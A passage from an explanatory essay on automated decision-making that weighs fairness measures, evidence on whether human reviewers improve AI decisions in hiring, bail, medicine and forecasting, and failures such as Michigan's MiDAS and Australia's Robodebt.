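A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest person in group A is almost four times as likely to get one. To lower group A's false-positive rate to group B's 5.2% while keeping 60% of group A's flags right, the system would have to miss 82% of the group's fraud. If the system had the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate in both groups, 85% of the flags in group A would be right, compared with 60% in group B. Flags can be equally reliable and error rates equal across the groups only if fraud is equally common in both or every flag is right.

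In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the PPV and the miss rate were the same for both groups, then by the formula this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. A better algorithm could make fewer errors, but unless it was nearly perfect, it couldn't satisfy everyone in this dispute.

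Someone therefore has to decide which inequality is worse. The argument for equal PPV is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct whoever receives it. Otherwise, investigators would have good reason to take flags on one group less seriously. The argument for equal false-positive rates is that an honest claimant in group A shouldn't be more likely to be flagged because other people in her group cheat. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical matter that statistics can't settle, but shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties for people who behaved the same way.

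The choice of fairness measure should depend heavily on what a flag leads to. If a flag stops someone's payments, errors harm honest claimants, and the office should look at false-positive rates first. If it only causes an investigator to open a file, the case for equal PPV is stronger. In the hospital, a high score brought help, so errors harmed the patients it missed. The office should also check base rates before anyone uses them to excuse a gap, since it may have found more fraud in group A because it looked harder there.

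### Whether a reviewer removes the bias

A reviewer can't correct an unfair output without some idea of what a fair one would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there may be no agreed "unbiased true outcome" to compare it with, and asks whether the developer's interpretation of fairness binds the reviewer.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants completed the first round without AI,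 then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on real language models and also tested it in the opposite direction.

The table gives the results for high-status jobs, with the participants' figures estimated from a statistical model of 1,526 usable rounds.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
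|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices by about 45 points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

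The set-up made it easy to copy the AI. The four candidates were equally good and time was short, so a participant lost nothing by letting the AI choose, and no one's job was at stake. Real recruiters can often see that one candidate is better, which gives them a reason to disagree with the AI.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, along with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups followed their AI's advice equally readily. Professionals without AI advice tended to favour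 women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI tended to favour men.

The influence was weaker than in the American experiment, since even an applicant whom the AI rated much higher than the alternative was chosen only about 55% of the time. But relying less on the AI didn't make the professionals fair. They overrode the fairer AI to suit their own preferences, and that AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Leaving out gender and nationality to make the banking model fairer also lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

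Doctors had the chance to correct the hospital algorithm, because they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it flagged. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the greatest predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

The main contrary result comes from Kaya and Bogers's study of 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, recruiters could look at 100 AI recommendations or skip them and search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854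 when they used it. Much of the improvement came from searches they made after looking at the list. The ratio was 0.876 for candidates found in those searches, compared with 0.791 for candidates taken from the list.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so those jobs may have differed from the rest. The search results also hid names and genders, so it is unclear how recruiters could have balanced their choices on purpose. Still, the study covers real work and suggests one reason the laboratory results were worse. Jobindex's recruiters contacted about 23 people per job and could look well beyond the AI's suggestions, whereas the American participants had only five CVs.

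Knowing about past discrimination may also help. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The civil servants did not follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made them more alert.

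### The bias of people working alone

A biased system may still be fairer than the people it replaces. Gao and colleagues modeled their study on field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. One, published in 2004, found that applications with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. A later one, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Most of the newer language models had smaller gaps than that, though gaps in one-word answers to a standard prompt aren't directly comparable with gaps in real callbacks.

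Human screening is often hasty too. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds per CV. According to *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a field study by Pisanelli found that automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

Software is also easier to test than people are. Gao and colleagues tested a single model on 48,048 applications under identical conditions, which would be impractical with a human manager. When an audit finds a fault, the developer can retrain the system, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. These are good reasons to compare a system with the people who would otherwise decide, rather than with an ideal of perfect fairness.

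AI systems can be tested for bias, but this helps only if somebody runs the test, and Wilson and colleagues note that independent audits of hiring systems are very rare. Errors in shared software can also affect applicants at many companies. Stanford HAI reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening and that most rely on the same few vendors. An applicant rejected by a biased algorithm may therefore face the same one at another company, where a single prejudiced manager would have no say.

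### Running a check by group

The office should choose the groups and the measure before anyone sees the results. If it makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference by luck. The office also needs to know who belongs to which group. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. It is better to collect the information but keep it from both the system and the reviewers.

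In hiring, the simplest measure is the share of each group that gets through. If software puts forward 60 of 200 men (30%) and 44 of 200 women (22%), the women's rate is 73% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 80% is a warning. Four more women would have raised the ratio to 80%, so with numbers this small the office should be cautious about a pass as well as a failure.

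When fraud is rare, the false-positive rate for fraud flags is fairly easy to estimate, because the number of honest claims is close to the total number of claims. In a group with 3,000 claims and 150 false flags, the rate is about 5%, provided that investigators examined every flag and judged it correctly. Comparing miss rates is much harder, because only about 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims are fraudulent. Investigators would have to examine about 4,700 unflagged claims, picked at random, to expect to find ten fraudulent ones.

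Paired tests avoid the need to know the right answer, since two otherwise identical applications should get the same result. Only pairs with different results reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, whereas a fair model would have split them about evenly. The number of pairs needed is roughly

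7.84 × share of pairs with different results ÷ gap²

The value 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. The sample sizes below use the same standard.

| Difference to detect | Approximate sample |
|---|---|
| False-positive rates of 5% and 10% | 430 honest claims from each group |
| False-positive rates of 5% and 6% | 8,100 honest claims from each group |
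| A 2-point gap, if 6% of pairs get different results | 1,200 pairs |
| A 0.5-point gap, if 6% of pairs get different results | 19,000 pairs |

With only 50 honest claimants from a small group, the office would expect two or three false flags at a rate of 5% and five at a rate of 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To get more evidence, the office can combine several years of claims. It can also copy real claims, change only the details that indicate the group, and check whether the output changes.

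If the check finds a gap, the office also has to find the people who were harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a way to rank individual decisions by how strongly bias appears to have affected them. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions uncovered 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size.

The office needs to repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026.

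## Judging whether a person will make the decision more accurate

An organisation that finds errors or bias in its system often responds by having a person check the output. Whether this makes the decisions more accurate is an empirical question, and some of the evidence is much older than machine learning.

### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same facts to predict outcomes such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. An expert can weigh the facts in her head, or a clerk can enter them into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about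 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which still favour the formula because it is cheaper.

Experts are less accurate than formulas partly because they weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. An investigator may treat a missing payslip as damning on Monday and as an oversight on Friday, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated, because it applied the psychologist's general approach consistently.

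Meehl allowed for an exception, which psychologists call the broken-leg case. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. An expert who overrode a formula only for reasons this strong would be more accurate than either the formula or her own unaided judgment, but people also override formulas for much weaker reasons.

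### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how often overriding an algorithm's recommendation helps. It covers 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail before trial. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

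By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct however well she chooses them, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

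That comparison is incomplete because nobody knows how the defendants she detained would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their results show roughly how often such defendants misbehave when nearly all of them are released.

At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

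The good judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that arrest was almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them.

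Angelova and colleagues also ran a test similar to Goldberg's, using a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the facts available to the first. The weaker judges did worse than this imitation, as Goldberg's psychologists had, but the good judges did better, which suggests that they were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked.

A court can't easily use this result to decide who gets to override. Each judge had about 610 cases and perhaps 110 overrides, and the researchers warn that the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The setting also made it hard for judges to add much. They generally decided from the written report, before a hearing that usually lasted under five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who questioned defendants properly might do better, though Grove and colleagues found that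 experts did relatively worse against formulas when they had access to interviews.

Overrides have had poor results in hiring as well as in bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments come from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126 because they reported how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together.

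Vaccaro and colleagues put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value in the table means the combination did worse.

| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
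| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually made better decisions with AI than without it, but the pair usually did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. So even if a vendor truthfully reports that staff make better decisions with its software, the software might be more accurate without the staff.

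Whether adding a person improved accuracy depended most on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

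The split by type of task is less certain. Decision tasks meant choosing from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing patients and classifying deepfakes as examples. Creative tasks, such as writing text, contributed only 34 results, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Most choices about people's benefits, bail or treatment are decision tasks, where combinations of people and AI did worse.

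These are averages over very different experiments, many of them with online volunteers on invented tasks, and most of the variation remains unexplained. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

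The studies also end in June 2023, before most of today's systems existed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain, which was a hopeful sign, but newer studies still find a loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating successor to the 2024 review, covers 1,955 comparisons with people alone and finds a similar benefit from AI (+0.53). A person and an AI together still do worse than whichever of the two does better alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown, but it has not disappeared with better AI. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI by itself, so the rest can't show whether the person and AI together did better than the AI alone.

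### Doctors, with and without the model

Medicine has the most direct tests of language models with professional users. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best known, though it is now dated. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

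The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who could consult it still scored well below what it achieved by itself.

The 92% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the researchers had refined their instructions to it over several attempts, while the doctors typed whatever they liked and had no training in using it. The trial also had only six cases, and the model's estimated 16-point lead over doctors working without it could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial with 92 doctors, on how to manage a patient's care, in which GPT-4 did raise scores, by 6.5 points, and added about two minutes per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium*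 that even there, doctors with the model did not clearly beat the model alone. The same was true in the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025).

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception. Students with a model diagnosed more accurately than either the model alone or students without it. These students were not yet qualified, so a doctor's involvement need not make a model less accurate.

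### The argument for AI alone

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that AI alone will probably outperform physicians using AI at several kinds of mental work, and may be ready to do some of that work alone by 2030. The paper is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) sets out their two-step argument.

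The essay first argues that AI is overtaking doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, other doctors rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the human doctors. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as doctors did, and its tests cost less, though the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

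The essay then argues that once AI is reliably better than doctors, a supervising doctor will make the results worse. It cites the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that this happens because experts are especially prone to distrust an algorithm, even after hearing that it is more accurate, and because doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it. They make an exception for radiology because, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) explains, AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

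Some of the authors would profit if regulators agreed. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile response in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose. They set aside a review of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet Goh and colleagues' trial, which supports their case, used GPT-4. Results from older models should not count only when they favor AI, although a weak result from an older model is less informative about today's models than a strong one.

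In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that doctors have to be in the loop and asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Patients may well not want that, but their preference isn't evidence that involving a doctor makes diagnoses more accurate.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made a better objection. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients usually don't know which details matter, so someone has to ask. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when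 it received the written version.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's illness from a script. One of them turned the worst headache of the patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cited a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could see the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is their best evidence, because nobody had edited the cases beforehand. However, the study covers patients who could describe their problem in a chat, and it compares the quality of recommendations, not how the patients fared.

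Testing AI on real records doesn't fully remove Wachter's objection either. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a test on 76 real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1-preview gave the right or a very close diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. But the model worked from triage notes, so a nurse had already seen the patient and decided what to record.

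A reader commenting on a blog post about the essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad takes the point further. The facts in a written case are already true and complete, so the experiment gives a doctor no chance to correct them, which she might do better than the AI. In a clinic, she might notice that the record is wrong or that the patient looks much sicker than he says. This explains how a doctor could be useless in the trial by Goh and colleagues and still be useful at work. It doesn't prove that she is, and in Zeltzer's study doctors apparently weren't.

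A different problem is that good scores on a task needn't make patients healthier, as Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. His example is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which AI help improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare that even a trial of 9,691 patients could not rule out a modest benefit. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show how an AI would have done alone.

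The first step of the JAMA argument is strong for diagnosis from a written record, where a hospital should now expect a good model to beat most doctors. The second step is a reasonable default for the same kind of work, but it relies on an average with many exceptions. There is little evidence about care as a whole. The essay's closest thing to a fair test covers a small, well-defined task. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary medical care.

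### Forecasting, where nobody prepares the case

Forecasting contests avoid the problem with written cases because their questions are about real events that haven't happened yet. No one can shape the facts to fit a known answer, and forecasts are judged against what happens. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run contests between professional forecasters and AI bots, and the professionals were clearly ahead up to spring 2025.

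An organisation that compared people with AI in spring 2025 would have correctly concluded that the people were better, but AI has improved quickly since then and that conclusion may already be out of date. The comparison needs repeating with each new model, because the value of a human check depends heavily on which of them is better.

Even if the bots drew level, neither party would have to be redundant. If two forecasters are equally accurate and neither leans consistently too high or too low, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

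(1 + *r*) ÷ 2

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), averaging halves the squared error. If they mostly miss in the same direction on the same questions (*r* = 0.8), it removes only a tenth. Equal scores leave open which of these is the case.

### When a person can add accuracy

In a yes-or-no decision, whenever a reviewer overrides the system, exactly one of them is right. She therefore makes the system's decisions more accurate only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In terms of the rates defined earlier, the condition is

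resistance rate × cases where only she was right > (1 − adoption rate) × cases where only the system was right

The left side counts the system's errors that she fixes, and the right side counts the errors she adds. If she and the system make the same mistakes, she is never right when the system is wrong, so she can't improve on it however careful she is.

The reviewer who judged 200 old claims was right on 150 of them when working alone. She switched to the system's answer on 60% of the claims where only it was right, and kept her own on 70% of those where only she was right. She could be given a more accurate system while her own accuracy and these two rates stayed the same.

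| | System right on 160 of 200 | System right on 190 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims where only she was right at first | 30 | 6 |
| Claims where only the system was right | 40 | 46 |
| Errors she fixes | 21 | 4 |
| Errors she adds | 16 | 18 |
| Right together | 165 | 176 |

She adds five correct decisions to the weaker system's total but removes 14 from the stronger one's, even though she is no more stubborn and no worse at the job. This could produce the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found without any difference in how well people judge the AI's advice. To match the stronger system's accuracy, she would have to accept its answer in about 91% of the cases where only it was right, or be much better at recognizing when it was wrong.

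The more accurate the system is, the stronger a reviewer's reason for overriding it must be. If the system is right 95% of the time, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 19. An override is then more likely right than wrong only if her reason for it is more than 19 times as likely to arise when the system is wrong as when it is right. That threshold is 4 times for a system that is right 80% of the time, and 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time. A vague feeling that something is off about a claimant is much too weak to meet any of these thresholds.

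Evidence that strong usually comes from something the system never received, like the brother's letter that explains the £4,000 in the claimant's account, and rarely from a second look at the facts the system has already used. Extra information doesn't always help. The weaker bail judges had plenty, and it made their decisions worse. But Angelova and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when the radiologists also had contextual information.

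Reviewers also have to learn which of their reasons are good, but most experiments gave them no chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and checked whether participants found out if their answers were right. When participants received explanations of the AI's answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if participants also learned the outcomes, and to do worse if they didn't. This compares different studies, so other differences among them may explain the result. Still, it fits the cases of the bird-watchers and the good judges, who had information besides the AI's account of its own answers.

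Whether an investigator can improve on the system's decisions depends on how accurate the system is on the cases she reviews. The benefits office's system is right on 94.9% of all claims, but only 27% of its flags are correct, so even weak evidence that a flagged claimant is honest makes clearing the claimant the better choice. Of the 9,330 claims it doesn't flag, all but 20 are honest. For fraud to be the more likely explanation for one of these, she would need evidence more than 465 times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest claimant. She can therefore greatly improve decisions on flagged claims, but would only do harm by refusing unflagged claims on a hunch.

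## Reasons to keep a person responsible besides accuracy

Even if the benefits office bought a system so accurate that its investigator could only make the decisions worse, it would still have four reasons to keep a person responsible. One faulty system can repeat a mistake in every case, someone has to choose between conflicting values, someone has to answer for the result, and a claimant should have the chance to be heard. Not all of these reasons require the investigator to open every file.

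### The same mistake in every file

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, which state law allowed to reach 400% of the overpayment. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of the agency's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

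| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because they handled different cases from the ones the program settled alone. Press reports often give the error rate as 93%, but that figure comes from an earlier, partial review covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

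In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat, so the original finding had treated a mistake as fraud. Other errors arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks for which she truthfully claimed benefits. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a fault in importing data often left the program without information it needed.

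Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme averaged people's income from tax records to work out what they should have received each fortnight, and demanded repayment of debts that often didn't exist. It affected more than 440,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, most of it in cancelled or refunded debts.

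Both systems went wrong without machine learning. They applied rules that people had written, and the Robodebt royal commission described the scheme's automation as a rigid set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether errors will happen all at once. If each of 10,000 decisions independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 500, and the actual number will nearly always be between 450 and 550. If there is instead a 5% chance that one rule is wrong for everybody, the expected number is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. An appeals office that could handle 500 errors every year might be overwhelmed by 10,000 in one year.

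People who follow a bad instruction repeat its mistakes too, as staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals were due to wage averaging, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A shared error is also easier to correct, since changing one rule fixes every later case, while 500 unrelated errors may need 500 separate corrections.

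Both points are right, but they assume that somebody notices the error and has the power to act. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. Yet tribunals did notice the error and ruled against income averaging in numerous cases, and the scheme still ran until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Having another employee review each file would have done little good if she had to apply the same formula.

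### When many employers share a model

A fault can also spread between unrelated organisations. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models compared their play with that of people already doing the job. The vendor reused each applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in many applications.

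On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. If every position had independently rejected people at that rate, about 3% of those who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 of those who applied for ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions have higher rejection rates than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce. They found no such excess when they did the same analysis for the 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies described earlier.

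Blanket rejection isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones, and the researchers didn't test whether the games predict performance at work. But they also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and 52 of the models recommended even the least successful applicant, so by the vendor's own measure everyone in the sample was suited to some jobs.

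*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the best case that shared models matter less than people fear. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose two firms each hire one person and both rank the candidates A, B, C. The first firm hires A, and the second hires B because A is taken. With different rankings, A or B might miss out instead of C, but there would still be one person without a job.

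Hedden and Raghavan take the worry that a shared model wastes information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that each firm can gain by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, even though the firms together can end up with worse hires. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so one firm can hire a good candidate whom another underrated. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one to recover this benefit, though they are unsure it would be practical.

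The fixed-jobs argument works less well for credit. If one lender wrongly refuses a customer, another lender with a different model can approve her without turning anyone else away. If both lenders use the same model, she gets no loan. The argument is also little help to candidate C if the shared ranking is wrong about him. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. Reviewers at each firm would help C only if they looked at rejected candidates and judged them on something other than the score.

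### Choosing between goods

Suppose the benefits office can raise the score at which its system flags a claim. The system would then flag 98 honest claims instead of 490, but catch 140 of the 200 fraudulent ones instead of 180. This would spare 392 honest people and miss 40 more frauds, so the change is worth making only if missing one fraud is less bad than wrongly flagging 9.8 honest claimants (392 ÷ 40).

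More data on fraud won't settle which option the office should choose. A better system would give the office better options, but unless the system was perfect, someone would still have to pick one, just as someone has to decide which measure of fairness matters more when two conflict.

An AI might predict quite well which option most citizens would choose, which would be useful evidence but wouldn't give the AI the authority to choose. When Michigan's fraud penalties were criticized, the official in charge said her agency couldn't lower them itself because the law set them, and she planned to raise the matter with legislators, according to the Associated Press (2017). Voters can remove legislators who set a penalty too high.

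Authority doesn't guarantee a good choice, though, because ministers can't weigh a trade-off properly if nobody tells them the drawbacks. Australia's Cabinet approved the budget measure that became Robodebt, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. The government promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that future proposals state whether they would need a change in the law, and that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings.

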